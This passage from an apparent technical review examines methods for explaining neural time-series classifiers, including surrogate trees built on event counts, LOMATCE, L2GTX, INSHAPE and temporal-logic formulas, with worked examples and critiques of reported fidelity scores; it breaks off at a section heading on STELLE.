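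*Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports that the tree equals the network in predictive accuracy, but the tree does not closely reproduce the network's predictions. Fidelity was only about 80%, so the two disagreed on roughly 43 of the 216 days. Since there are only two possible answers, either the network or the tree was right each time they disagreed. The network was right on 133 days in total and the tree on 131, so each must have been right on about half of those 43 days.

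Fidelity reached nearly 80% with the first test, and further tests hardly improved it. Craven called this disappointing, but he simulated trading on the predictions and found that the tree's profits and losses closely followed the network's. He argued that many of the network's predictions are close to zero, where a tiny difference turns "up" into "down", and that the tree mostly disagrees with the network there. He had more direct evidence from a network that controls lifts in a simulated building, where the two disagreed mainly when the network's ratings for stopping and continuing were almost equal.

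Even five tests can be hard to interpret. The first checks whether at least five of ten conditions hold, and there are 252 ways to choose five conditions from ten. One condition is that a measure based on the Swiss franc is below 0.39, and another is that the same measure is below 0.16, so a value below 0.16 counts twice. A person can work through the test for a particular day, but it is hard to put into words what it detects.

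### From series to counts of events

An FCN takes the series itself as input, so a tree has no ready-made indicators to use. In *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024) create indicators from event primitives, the simple shapes that Kadous introduced.

The method starts with a trained classifier and its test set. A program finds every rise and fall in each test series and records its start time, duration and average slope. It also records the time and value of each peak and dip.

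The program then groups similar events with K-means clustering, treating each of the four event types separately. K-means starts with k centres and assigns every event to its nearest centre. It moves each centre to the average of its events, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. To choose k, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio use the silhouette score. For one event, let a be the average distance to the other events in its cluster, and b the average distance to the events in the nearest other cluster. The score is

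(b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

A score near 1 means the event is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. The program tries several values of k and keeps the one with the highest average score.

For example, the engine recording from the previous section and its reversal together have four peaks, at (2, 3), (9, 4), (2, 4) and (9, 3), in minutes and degrees. If we group them into an early and a late cluster, each peak is 1 away from the other peak in its cluster and, on average, about 7.04 away from the peaks in the other cluster. The score is therefore (7.04 − 1)/7.04, or 0.86. If we split the late cluster into a high and a low peak, the average score falls to 0.43, because a peak alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The silhouette score therefore favours two clusters.

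The next step is to fill in a table like the one in TClass, with a row for each series and a column for each cluster. Each cell holds the number of events from that series in that cluster. Both engine recordings have one early peak and one late peak, so they have the same counts in the peak columns and the difference in height is lost. This loss is more likely than in TClass because K-means and the silhouette score don't use the class labels.

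The clusters also depend on the units of measurement. Start times in a heartbeat run from 0 to 95, while the average slopes in the published rules are all below 1. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio do not mention rescaling these values. Without rescaling, distances depend almost entirely on time, so a steep rise and a gentle one at the same moment would usually be in the same cluster.

The program joins the columns for the four event types and adds the black box's label for each series. It fits a decision tree to 70% of the rows and keeps the other 30% for testing. It can't generate extra rows as TREPAN does, because the network takes a whole series as input and a row of counts does not determine one. For ECG200, the tree is fitted to just 35 series, whereas TREPAN used at least 1,000 rows to choose each test in its tree. Running the network on its own training series would supply more rows with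 little extra computation, although a network may perform unusually well on series it was trained on.

Last comes pruning, which removes branches that contribute little. The method used here, cost-complexity pruning, looks for the tree with the smallest value of

error + α × number of leaves,

where α is the penalty for each extra leaf. Suppose a tree with 20 leaves has an error of 10% and a cut-down version with 5 leaves has an error of 13%. With α = 0.003, the totals are 0.16 and 0.145, so the smaller tree wins. With α = 0.001 they are 0.12 and 0.135, and the larger tree wins.

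The 2024 paper presents the counts as a change to Kadous's original method, which recorded only presence or absence. The change noticeably improved the trees, especially on some datasets. But the counts already appear in a preliminary study, *Explaining Deep Learning Time Series Classification Models* (Mekonnen, Dondio and Longo, 2023). That study explained an LSTM and also gave the tree some features of the whole series, such as its mean and highest value. Fidelity ranged from 85.8% to 88.0% on three datasets. The tree for ECG200 had 5 nodes, and the one for FordA had 87. The 2024 paper drops the whole-series features and adds pruning and a measure of stability.

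### The scores on four datasets

Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio tested the 2024 version on an FCN and an LSTM-FCN. Each cell below lists the FCN's result first. The scores are averages over repeated runs.

| Dataset | Fidelity | Tree accuracy | Stability | Nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 10 / 10 | 3 / 4 |
| GunPoint | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 12 / 12 | 4 / 4 |
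| FordA | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 42 / 41 | 8 / 8 |
| FordB | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.79 | 42 / 37 | 8 / 7 |

The paper doesn't give the number of series used to compute each score, but we can work it out from the splits. We can also calculate the score of a tree that has no tests and always returns the more common label.

| Dataset | Test series | Held out from the tree | Effect of one series on fidelity | Share of the larger class |
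|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 50 | 15 | 6.7 points | 67% |
| GunPoint | 50 | 15 | 6.7 points | 50% |
| FordA | 738 | 221 | 0.5 points | 51% |
| FordB | 667 | 200 | 0.5 points | 51% |

With 15 series, a single tree can match the black box on 13 (0.87) or 14 (0.93), but it cannot score 0.89. The average over many runs may well be reliable, but someone who extracts one tree for their own classifier has only one coarse score, and a single unusual heartbeat changes it by almost seven percentage points.

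The ECG200 score also has a high baseline. If the FCN returns the two labels about as often as they occur in the data, a tree that always returns "normal" agrees with it on about 10 of the 15 series. A fidelity of 0.89 means they agree on about 13, so the extracted tree's rules add about three matches. On the other three datasets the baseline is close to 50%, so similar scores are better evidence that the trees have captured some of the classifier's behavior.

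The paper reports a fidelity of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.74 for the GunPoint tree, but these scores are inconsistent if they were measured on the same series. The FCN labels 99% of GunPoint series correctly, and on those series the tree is correct exactly when it agrees with the FCN. Its fidelity and accuracy can therefore differ by at most one percentage point.

One possible explanation is that accuracy was measured on the 15 held-out series and fidelity on all 50, including the 35 that the tree learned from. A fidelity of 0.94 on those 35 and 0.74 on the other 15 would average 0.88. The paper's definition of fidelity divides by the total number of instances without specifying which ones. If this explanation is correct, fidelity on new GunPoint series is about 0.74, and the other fidelity scores are probably too high as well.

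To measure stability, Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio made small changes to the series that did not affect the black box's label, then checked whether the tree's output also stayed the same. A score of 0.64 on GunPoint suggests that the tree changed its label in about 36% of cases. If the tree matched the black box on 88% of the original series, it would match on between 52% and 76% of the altered ones, depending on which labels changed. The tree therefore seems to follow the black box much less closely on slightly altered recordings than on the originals.

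The way the program defines events probably contributes to this. The readings 0, 1, 2, 3 contain one rise. If the third reading changes to 0.9, the series has two rises, a fall, a peak and a dip. A little noise can therefore alter several counts, even if the overall shape is the same and the network has learned to ignore such noise.

The small datasets give smaller trees. The node counts include leaves, so a tree with 10 nodes has five or six rules and one with 42 has about 21. To find out when the FCN reports a fault in FordA, a reader has to collect every rule that ends in that label, perhaps ten of them, some with as many as eight conditions. Tree size also varies greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 nodes for the FCN on FordA. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio attribute this mainly to the automatic choice of α and suggest that choosing it by hand could give more readable trees.

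### What the ECG200 rules count

The 2024 paper prints three rules for ECG200. Each describes an event and then gives a threshold.

| Rule | Rise from point 70 to 71 | Fall from point 23 to 29 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average value 0.79, ≤ 12.5 | Average value −0.07, ≤ 3.5 | Infarction |
| 2 | Average value 0.93, > 12.5 | Average value −0.07, < 3.5 | Normal |
| 3 | Average value 0.79, > 12.5 | No condition | Normal |

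The condition on the rise is printed as "0.79 ≤ 12.5" in rule 1, which is always true, and as "0.79 > 12.5" in rule 3, which is never true. So 12.5 must be a limit on the number in the table's column, which is the count of rises in one cluster, and not on the slope. Since counts are whole numbers, "≤ 12.5" means at most 12 rises.

But no heartbeat can rise 13 times between point 70 and point 71. At least one step without a rise must separate any two rises, so 13 rises take up at least 25 of the series' 95 steps. The cluster must therefore cover at least a quarter of the heartbeat. "From 70 to 71" is the average position of all the rises in the cluster, and a given series may have no rise at that exact place. For example, two rises that start at points 60 and 80 have an average start of 70.

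In rule 3, the tree therefore checks whether a long stretch of the beat contains many separate rises, which is closer to a measure of how jagged the signal is. A cardiologist would naturally misread the rule as "a sharp rise late in the beat means normal". Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio write that each rule highlights particular time steps, but a cluster this wide does not pick out a time step. It would help to print the cluster's range, as Kadous and Sammut do for TClass, along with the count. The condition might then read "more than 12 rises start between points 55 and 90" (the end points are invented).

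The rules also don't form a complete tree. Every series that satisfies rule 2 satisfies rule 3, if both refer to the same cluster. No rule covers a series with at most 12 of the rises and at least 4 of the falls, but every path in a tree must end in a label. The most likely explanation is a misprint in rule 2. If that rule applied to exactly those series, the tree would be complete and would return "infarction" only when both counts are low. Rule 2 has the value 0.93 where the other rules have 0.79, which might be another misprint or might mean that the rule refers to a different cluster.

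The rules in the 2023 study have similar problems. They all use the number of dips in a cluster centred on point 66:

- At most 11 dips: normal.
- 12 to 20 dips: infarction.
- More than 20 dips: infarction.

The test at 20 doesn't change the label, so one test would have been enough. The rules from the two studies also seem to conflict. In 2023 many dips led to "infarction", and in 2024 many rises led to "normal", even though a rise follows every dip. Both could be correct, because the studies explained different networks and the clusters may cover different parts of the beat. Still, it would be unwise to conclude from either set of rules how neural networks recognise a heart attack.

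Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio suggest that domain experts could supply definitions to make the rules easier to read. They plan to test the trees on people but have not yet done so, and they acknowledge that fidelity alone does not ensure that an explanation is faithful. They also have not yet tried series with several channels, where they expect the trees to be larger and harder to interpret. Mekonnen and Longo's later method, L2GTX, combines explanations of single predictions into a description of each class, instead of fitting one tree to the whole classifier.

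## How are explanations of single predictions combined into a class description?

A surrogate tree has to imitate a network on every kind of series at once. Imitating it only on series similar to a given one is easier, and a simple weighted sum may match the network's outputs well enough. Researchers can therefore explain many predictions one at a time and then summarise the explanations for each class. Mekonnen and colleagues do this in L2GTX, which builds on LOMATCE, a method for explaining single predictions. Both methods describe a series by its rises, falls, peaks and dips, as does the tree fitted to event counts.

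### Explaining one prediction with LOMATCE

LOMATCE adapts LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain a document's label, LIME removes random words and records the classifier's output for each shortened version. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, with one weight per word. A large positive weight means the output for the label tends to fall when the word is removed.

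A time series has no words to remove. Some versions of LIME cut it into segments of fixed width instead, but a cut can fall in the middle of an important pattern. An early version of LOMATCE, which Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024) present in *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives*, uses events as its features. It has four steps:

1. The program makes many copies of the series and overwrites random stretches of them with zeros, the mean of the stretch or the mean of the whole series.
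2. It gives each copy the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has 0.02. The distance is dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to line up two series before comparing them.
3. It finds the events in all the copies, groups similar ones with K-means, and counts how many events each copy has in each cluster.
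4. It runs the network on the copies and fits a ridge regression, which predicts the network's probability for a class from the event counts.

The regression chooses one number β per cluster so as to minimise

sum over copies of [weight × (network's probability − predicted probability)²] + λ × (sum of the squared βs).

The last term keeps the βs small, and λ sets how strongly. A cluster's β is its importance for this prediction.

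Unlike the surrogate tree, LOMATCE can produce as many rows as it needs, because it alters the series first and counts the events afterwards.

Suppose we explain a "fault" label for the engine recording with its two peaks. The table gives the probability of "fault" that two invented networks return for four copies of the recording.

| Copy | Early peaks | Late peaks | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
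| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Early peak flattened | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Late peak flattened | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Both flattened | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we weight the copies equally, set λ to zero and add a constant term. For network A, the best fit is 0.2 + 0.1 × early peaks + 0.6 × late peaks. It reproduces all four outputs, so R² is 1. It also correctly gives most of the importance to the late peak.

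Network B responds only when both peaks are present. The best-fitting weighted sum is 0.025 + 0.35 × early peaks + 0.35 × late peaks, with an R² of 0.67. This sum adds 0.35 for each peak by itself, although neither peak has any effect without the other. A weighted sum can therefore reach an R² of 0.67 and still omit the interaction that determines a prediction.

Flattening a stretch also removes its rise, peak and fall together, so their counts change together from copy to copy. This makes it hard to determine from the regression which of the three the network responded to, and ridge regression tends to spread the importance over all of them.

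The choice of replacement values matters too. LOMATCE's average fidelity for an FCN was 0.76 on ECG200 and 0.64 on GunPoint when stretches of a series were replaced with zeros, but 0.67 and 0.44 when they were replaced with means. Mekonnen and colleagues averaged results across 100 series per dataset, supposedly from test sets that held only 30, so some series probably counted more than once or came from different splits. The full paper, *LOMATCE* (Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio, 2025), reports that the method found the important parts of a series better than competing methods on some datasets.

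### Averaging, and why it loses information

The simplest way to combine explanations is to average them. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies* (Mekonnen, 2025) describes an older method that averages the class activation maps of all training series in a class. Each map shows how much each part of a series contributed to a label.

Suppose half the maps have a mark of 1 at point 20 and the other half have a mark of 1 at point 60. The average is then 0.5 at both points, as it would be if every map had a mark of 0.5 at both. So we cannot tell from the average whether the network uses one pattern or the other, or both together. Averaging also blurs any pattern that occurs at different times in different series. In addition, class activation maps require a network that averages its last layer over time, as the FCN does.

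Describing explanations as events makes it possible to group similar patterns before combining them. Implet similarly finds the stretches of the series itself that contribute most to each prediction, then clusters them to explain a group of predictions together.

### How L2GTX merges events

L2GTX starts by randomly sampling 15 series per class from ECG200, GunPoint and Coffee, and 30 per class from FordA, FordB and CBF. CBF is a synthetic dataset with three classes of shape, called cylinder, bell and funnel. For FordA, the sample is 60 of 4,921 series in total, or about 1%.

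The sample appears to be based on the true labels rather than the network's predictions. An FCN with an accuracy of 0.87 would mislabel about two of 15 heartbeats, so a description of "infarction" could include explanations of heartbeats that the network classified as "normal". *Guided by Stars* (2025), which builds a classifier from temporal logic, uses true labels for its class formulas so that they describe the classes rather than the model's biases.

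LOMATCE explains each sampled series, and L2GTX keeps the clusters with the largest importance. One heartbeat may have a cluster of rises around point 68 and another a cluster around point 71. To group clusters that count as the same pattern, L2GTX uses hierarchical clustering, separately for each event type. Each cluster starts as its own group. L2GTX joins the two closest groups, records the distance between them, and repeats this until one group remains. It then keeps only the joins whose distance is below the pth percentile of the recorded distances.

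Suppose 30 heartbeats each supply two clusters of rises. Joining all 60 clusters into one group takes 59 joins. At p = 25, the program keeps 15 of these joins, which leaves 45 groups, and at p = 95 it keeps 56, which leaves four. The percentile therefore almost completely determines the number of groups, regardless of how similar the events are. Mekonnen and colleagues observe that the number of merged clusters falls steadily as p rises, but the procedure guarantees that it can never increase. They use p = 95 for the descriptions they print.

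### How L2GTX chooses examples

The program next builds a table with a row for each series and a column for each merged cluster. A cell holds the total importance of that series' events in that cluster. The global importance of a cluster is

I = √(sum of the absolute values in its column).

The formula comes from SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed to pick a few explained predictions for a person to read. SP-LIME tries to pick examples that together cover as many important features as possible. It does this greedily, at each step picking the example that adds the most importance not yet covered. This always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

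Here is an invented table for four heartbeats. L2GTX may choose two of them.

| Heartbeat | Early dip | Late rise | High peak | Late fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Column total | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Global importance I | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Heartbeat A covers the early dip and the late rise, which gives 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. B gives 1.6, C gives 0.8 and D gives 1.0, so the program picks A. Only the high peak and the late fall remain uncovered. B would now add 0.6, C nothing and D 1.0, so the program picks D, although B scored higher at first. A and D cover every cluster. If the budget allowed a third heartbeat, B and C would both add nothing, and the published algorithm does not specify how to choose between them.

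L2GTX then collects the events of the chosen heartbeats and reports the mean and standard deviation of their times. It also reports the duration of rises and falls and the height of peaks and dips, but not how steep the rises and falls are. In the example, the description of the early dip would come from A alone. If the dip starts at point 20 in A and point 34 in B, the reader sees only 20. Choosing examples that overlap as little as possible makes sense when a person will read each one, as in SP-LIME, but it is less suitable for estimating how much a pattern varies within a class.

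The standard deviation helps identify clusters that are too wide. Rises that start at points 10, 12, 80 and 82 have a mean of 46 and a standard deviation of 35. No rise starts anywhere near 46, but the large standard deviation at least shows that the starting points are spread out. The surrogate tree's published rules gave only the mean.

### When the same event has opposite effects

An event that raises the probability of a label in one series may lower it in another. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spike in a heart signal, which may mean something different during exercise than at rest. The paper introduces an explainer that takes the whole series into account when it looks for important patterns. On synthetic data in which identical patterns matter in some series and not in others, its score for ranking important points above unimportant ones was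 on average 30% higher than that of the strongest competing method. These datasets were built to contain such patterns, so we cannot infer from the result how often they occur in real recordings.

L2GTX would handle such an event badly. Suppose a late rise has an importance of 0.5 in five heartbeats and −0.5 in five others. The formula for I uses absolute values, so the rise gets the same global importance as a rise with 0.5 in all ten. Within a single heartbeat, however, opposite effects cancel. If L2GTX merges two clusters with importances of 0.4 and −0.3, the cell contains 0.1.

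In the greedy step, a series covers a cluster only if its cell for that cluster is above zero. So no series covers a cluster that always lowers the probability of the class, even if that cluster has a high global importance. For example, a network may well label a heartbeat "normal" because a certain dip is missing, and L2GTX could leave that dip out of the description.

### What "global faithfulness" measures

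Mekonnen and colleagues evaluate the descriptions with a score called global faithfulness. The table shows this score for the lowest and highest values of p they tried, averaged over the classes and three random seeds.

| Dataset | FCN, p = 25 | FCN, p = 95 | LSTM-FCN, p = 25 | LSTM-FCN, p = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.831 |
| GunPoint | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.617 | 0.638 |
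| Coffee | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.617 | 0.608 |
| FordA | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.618 | 0.627 |
| FordB | 0.675 | 0.673 | 0.661 | 0.655 |
| CBF | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.519 | 0.502 |

The scores are lowest for the LSTM-FCN on CBF. Although the network classifies this dataset almost perfectly, event counts account for only half of the variation in its output around a typical series.

No score changes by more than 0.021 between p = 25 and p = 95. Mekonnen and colleagues conclude that L2GTX can compress the explanations into a few clusters without losing faithfulness to the network. This conclusion does not follow, because of how they define the score:

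global faithfulness = average R² of the LOMATCE explanations for the chosen series.

LOMATCE fits each explanation before L2GTX merges them, and the formula for the score does not use the merged description. Swapping the printed descriptions of "normal" and "infarction" would therefore not change the score. Merging can affect the score only by changing which series L2GTX chooses.

Even that effect is limited by the budget, which Mekonnen and colleagues set equal to the number of series sampled per class. If the program chooses separately within each class, it has to take all 15 heartbeats, so neither the greedy step nor p affects the result. The class-by-class averages suggest this reading, but the published algorithm puts all the classes in one table. With a single table, the program takes 15 of 30 series for ECG200, GunPoint and Coffee, 30 of 60 for FordA and FordB, and 30 of 90 for CBF.

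The average fidelity over half the sample would be steady even if the program chose that half at random. In the 2024 tests by Mekonnen and colleagues, the fidelity of single explanations on ECG200 had a standard deviation of 0.08. With the same spread, the average for 15 heartbeats drawn at random from 30 would typically be within about 0.015 of the average for all 30. The FCN's scores on ECG200 at the four values of p range from 0.780 to 0.792. Differences this small could also come from the random changes LOMATCE makes, if the program reran LOMATCE for each p.

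The table is therefore useful evidence about LOMATCE on six datasets, but it provides none about the class descriptions.

### How to test the merged description

A direct test would use the description to predict the network's labels on series that were not used to build it. For each new heartbeat, a program could count the events in every merged cluster, multiply the counts by the cluster's average importance for each class, and return the class with the higher total. Comparing the description's fidelity at p = 25 and p = 95 would then show how much merging reduces it.

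The printed descriptions are not enough for this test because they list clusters with importances that add up to one but give no rule for combining them. A reader can learn that a peak matters for "infarction" but cannot work out what the network would return for a heartbeat that has the peak and lacks the other listed events. For that, the program would have to supply the signed importances and a constant term.

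Another way to test a class description is to alter new series. If the description of "infarction" highlights an early dip, filling in that dip should lower the network's probability of "infarction" more than flattening an equally long stretch elsewhere. In 2025, Mekonnen planned to compare L2GTX with other methods by how much performance drops, but the 2026 results do not include this comparison.

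Researchers who work on tabular data have already tested combined explanations. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes merging rules for single predictions step by step and keeping the collection that best balances fidelity against size. GLocalX, summarised in *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023), also merges similar explanations in a hierarchy. *CFIRE* (2025) turns local explanations into rules for a whole model and tests this method on 50 accurate black boxes per task, because equally accurate models can work in different ways.

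In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) keep a small set of the local models without merging them. The set can make its own predictions, so they can compare it directly with the black box. On many problems, as few as five local models imitated the black box well. Something similar might work for LOMATCE, but each of its explanations has its own event clusters, which a program would first have to match to a new series.

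Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with a simulated user who had to choose between two text classifiers that looked equally accurate, although one relied more on misleading features. The simulated user chose correctly more often with SP-LIME's examples than with random ones, especially when there were only a few examples. In a test with people, 75% picked the better classifier from random examples and a larger share did so from SP-LIME's, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). But SP-LIME shows people whole examples, each with its own explanation, so these results are not evidence that a merged summary would work as well.

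### INSHAPE: what happens when shared patterns replace individual ones

*INSHAPE* tests merged patterns. INSHAPE is itself a classifier designed to be interpretable, so its patterns do not explain a separate black box.

INSHAPE cuts each series into segments at points where the signal's behaviour changes, with a penalty for every cut. A small neural network, the selector, then gives each segment a probability of being kept. During training, INSHAPE randomly keeps or drops each segment according to that probability. It sets dropped segments to zero, which leaves the others in their original positions. A second network, the predictor, labels the series from the remaining segments. The two networks train together to minimise classification error plus a penalty on the amount kept. The kept segments are the shapelets for that series.

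INSHAPE gives the predictor only the segments it keeps, so we know which part of the series the predictor used. On the UCR datasets, it keeps 2.4 segments per series on average, and together they cover 49% of the series. The predictor is a deep network, and INSHAPE does not explain how the network gets from those segments to a label.

INSHAPE's average accuracy was 0.8405 on the 128 UCR datasets and 0.7429 on the 30 UEA datasets. The best competing shapelet methods reached 0.7820 and 0.7277. The first of these was a version of SoftShape modified to use only selected segments. The original SoftShape, which also uses the rest of the series, scored 0.8400, so INSHAPE is about as accurate with less of the input. INSHAPE's UCR average may not be comparable with those for the FCN and LITE, because it was trained on 60% of the series instead of the archive's own split.

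INSHAPE describes classes by collecting the selected segments from all training series and clustering them within each class, again using dynamic time warping. It tries 5 to 15 clusters per class, picks the number by silhouette score and removes near-duplicates. The cluster centres are population-level shapelets, patterns that many series share.

The INSHAPE paper then replaces each selected segment with the nearest population-level shapelet, stretched or compressed to fit, and runs the predictor on the result. Accuracy on 18 UCR datasets was 0.8145. The paper takes this as confirmation that the shared shapelets are faithful, because the best competing method scored 0.7876 on the same datasets. However, INSHAPE scored 0.8677 with its own segments in a separate experiment on what appear to be the same 18 datasets. Replacing those segments raised the error rate from 13.2% to 18.6%, about 40%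 more mistakes.

The labels must have changed for at least 5.3% of series on average. The true share may be higher, because accuracy does not drop when one wrong label changes to another or when the replacement happens to correct a mistake.

It is unclear how much of the loss comes from the shared shapes themselves, because the predictor trained on real segments and may respond badly to stretched cluster centres even when their general shape is right. Retraining it on the replaced series would help separate the two causes. On the other hand, the test keeps a lot of information about each series. The selector still determines how many segments to keep, where they are and how long they last, and only their shapes come from the population. A class description that gave only the typical shapes would lack this information.

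INSHAPE also reports how often each class uses each shared shapelet. In ECG5000, a dataset of heartbeats with five classes, these frequencies separate some classes well. Class 0 mostly uses shapelet 1 early in the beat and shapelet 12 later, while class 4 uses shapelet 5 later. But shapelets 1 and 5 are the most common in both class 3 and class 4, in similar proportions, so the frequencies are little help in explaining how the predictor tells these two classes apart. It could be using the order of the segments, their exact positions or small differences in shape. INSHAPE's developers also point out that abnormal heartbeats vary so much between patients that a fixed pattern for the whole population may miss what matters in one patient's recording.

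## How are class descriptions written in temporal logic obtained?

INSHAPE's frequencies do not record the order in which patterns occur. Formulas in Signal Temporal Logic (STL) can express order and set time limits, so several research groups use STL to write class descriptions. Some learn a formula from labeled series and use it to classify new ones, some extract formulas from an existing classifier, and others build new classifiers that contain formulas.

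Only extraction explains an existing black box, and few papers attempt it. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* that most earlier work with signal temporal logic (STL) describes whole classes without explaining single predictions.

### Learning a formula from labelled series

In *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*, Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024) learn a decision tree whose tests are short STL formulas. Most tree learners choose one test at a time, starting at the root, and never revise an earlier choice. A test that looks best on its own may leave two groups whose classes no second test can separate well. Liang and colleagues avoid this by choosing all the tests, time windows, thresholds and leaf labels together.

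The task is written as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. These whole numbers represent yes-or-no choices, such as whether to put a certain test at the root. Each series follows the tests down the tree to a leaf, which gives it a label. The solver maximises the number of series labelled correctly. Given enough time, it finds the tree of a fixed depth that is most accurate on the training series.

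The number of options is large. A recording with 61 time steps has 1,891 possible windows, and the solver has to consider all of them for every test. Two properties of STL reduce the work:

- Raising the threshold in "eventually x ≥ c" by some amount lowers every series' margin by the same amount. A program can therefore compute the margins once for each window and adjust them for any threshold.
- "Eventually x ≥ c" is true exactly when "always x < c" is false. The program needs only one of them, because it can swap the branches below the test.

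One of the test datasets contains simulated tracks of ships, each with 61 positions. Normal ships head straight for the harbour. The others turn towards an island, and some of them then return to the open sea. The learned tree has two tests and labels a track "normal" if both of these conditions hold:

- The y coordinate stays above 23.17 from step 13 to step 59.
- The x coordinate stays below 25.48 from step 50 to step 59.

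Liang and colleagues read the second condition as the ship entering the harbour at some point between steps 50 and 59. But the formula requires x to be low for the whole window, so a ship that arrives at step 55 would count as abnormal.

We get a class description from a tree by using "or" to join all the rules that end in the same label. On Trace, a dataset of simulated signals from a nuclear plant, the description of class 3 has three rules with three conditions each. The division into three rules may come from the tree rather than from three kinds of series in the class. The tree labels all 200 series correctly, but it learned from those same series, and the experiments put no penalty on extra tests. A smaller tree with fewer rules might have done equally well. The published objective includes a term for tree size, but it adds the number of tests instead of subtracting it, so using the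 term would reward larger trees.

### Formulas with a statistical guarantee

A learned formula labels every series, even one that barely satisfies it. Li and colleagues therefore combine STL with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%.

The method decides which labels belong in the set by scoring each pair of a series and a label. The score is 0 if the formula's margin clearly supports the label, 1 if the margin is close to zero, and a large number M if it clearly contradicts the label. Li and colleagues set the limit for "close to zero" to the smallest absolute margin among the series that the formula classifies correctly in a subset of the held-out data.

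Suppose another 19 held-out series have known labels. The method sorts their 19 scores and, for 90% coverage, takes the 18th smallest as a cutoff. If 17 series score 0, one scores 1 and one scores M, the cutoff is 1. A new series with a clearly positive margin gets only the positive label, because the negative label would score M. A new series with a margin near zero scores 1 for both labels, so it gets both, which shows the user that the formula is not enough to determine its class.

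The 90% is an average over new series from the same source, and it may be lower for one class or for an unusual kind of recording. Li and colleagues also build a smoothed version of this procedure into the training, so that the learned formula produces small sets. They report smaller sets and fewer errors than with competing methods.

### When the labels come from a black box

Both methods learn from true labels, but they could also learn from a network's labels. If the network's output replaced each true label, the program by Liang and colleagues would maximise fidelity instead of accuracy, with no other change. With conformal prediction, the network would also have to label the held-out series. The prediction set would then contain the network's label at least 90% of the time, which would be a useful guarantee for a surrogate.

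However, errors have to be treated differently when the labels come from a network. A good formula may ignore a wrongly labelled recording in an archive as noise, but a surrogate has to reproduce the network's mistakes too. Simplifying the surrogate's formula may also remove a test that affects only a few odd series. Such a test may look like overfitting when the labels are true, but with a network's labels it may capture the behaviour that a safety engineer most needs to know about.

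The network may also need a longer formula than the data, because it need not rely on the two conditions that separate the ships.

In 2023, Sciavicco, Stan and colleagues proposed a method that starts from a trained model. The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Its trees are "modal", meaning here that their tests use interval temporal logic. A person can read each tree but cannot follow the votes of a hundred, so the method searches for a short set of rules. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many candidates, alters and combines the best ones, and repeats. The search is easier for a forest than for an FCN because a forest already consists of readable conditions, while for an FCN someone has to supply them.

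Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted automata from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. An automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each input symbol. The method uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. The method runs the network to find out whether a sequence belongs to the class. It checks a proposed automaton against a coarse map of the network's internal states and refines the map when the two disagree. L* has to try every symbol after each sequence in its own table, so it needs a finite alphabet, but the readings in a heartbeat can take any value. A researcher could first convert the readings to letters for "low", "middle" and "high", but the automaton would then treat all heartbeats with the same letters alike.

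### Classifiers with formulas inside

Most neural methods that involve temporal logic produce new classifiers. *Guided by Stars* describes one example, the neural-symbolic temporal trees that Pagliarini and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which a neural network computes features of the series and the tree splits on them. The path through such a tree is easy to follow, but a test such as "feature 12 exceeds 0.4 on a later interval" helps only if the reader knows what feature 12 detects.

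*Neuro-symbolic Models for Interpretable Time Series Classification using Temporal Logic Description* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combines a neural network with STL to get a classifier that can be written as a readable formula. Ferfoglia's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Time Series Classification via Temporal Logic Embeddings*, quotes the formula this method produced for ECG200. The formula has no temporal operators and only requires the signal to be at most −2.22 at point 32, −0.839 at point 37, −0.406 at point 38 and −0.144 at point 39. Tests at fixed points like these also make an ordinary decision tree hard to interpret on heartbeats, so a rule written in temporal logic does not necessarily describe a pattern over time.

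The thesis also quotes a rule that does describe a sequence, from the TemporalRule method. In this rule, the slope stays below 0.16 until some moment between points 22 and 27, when it lies between 0.41 and 0.91. TemporalRule's accuracy on ECG200 was 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the method by Yan and colleagues.

### How STELLE represents a series

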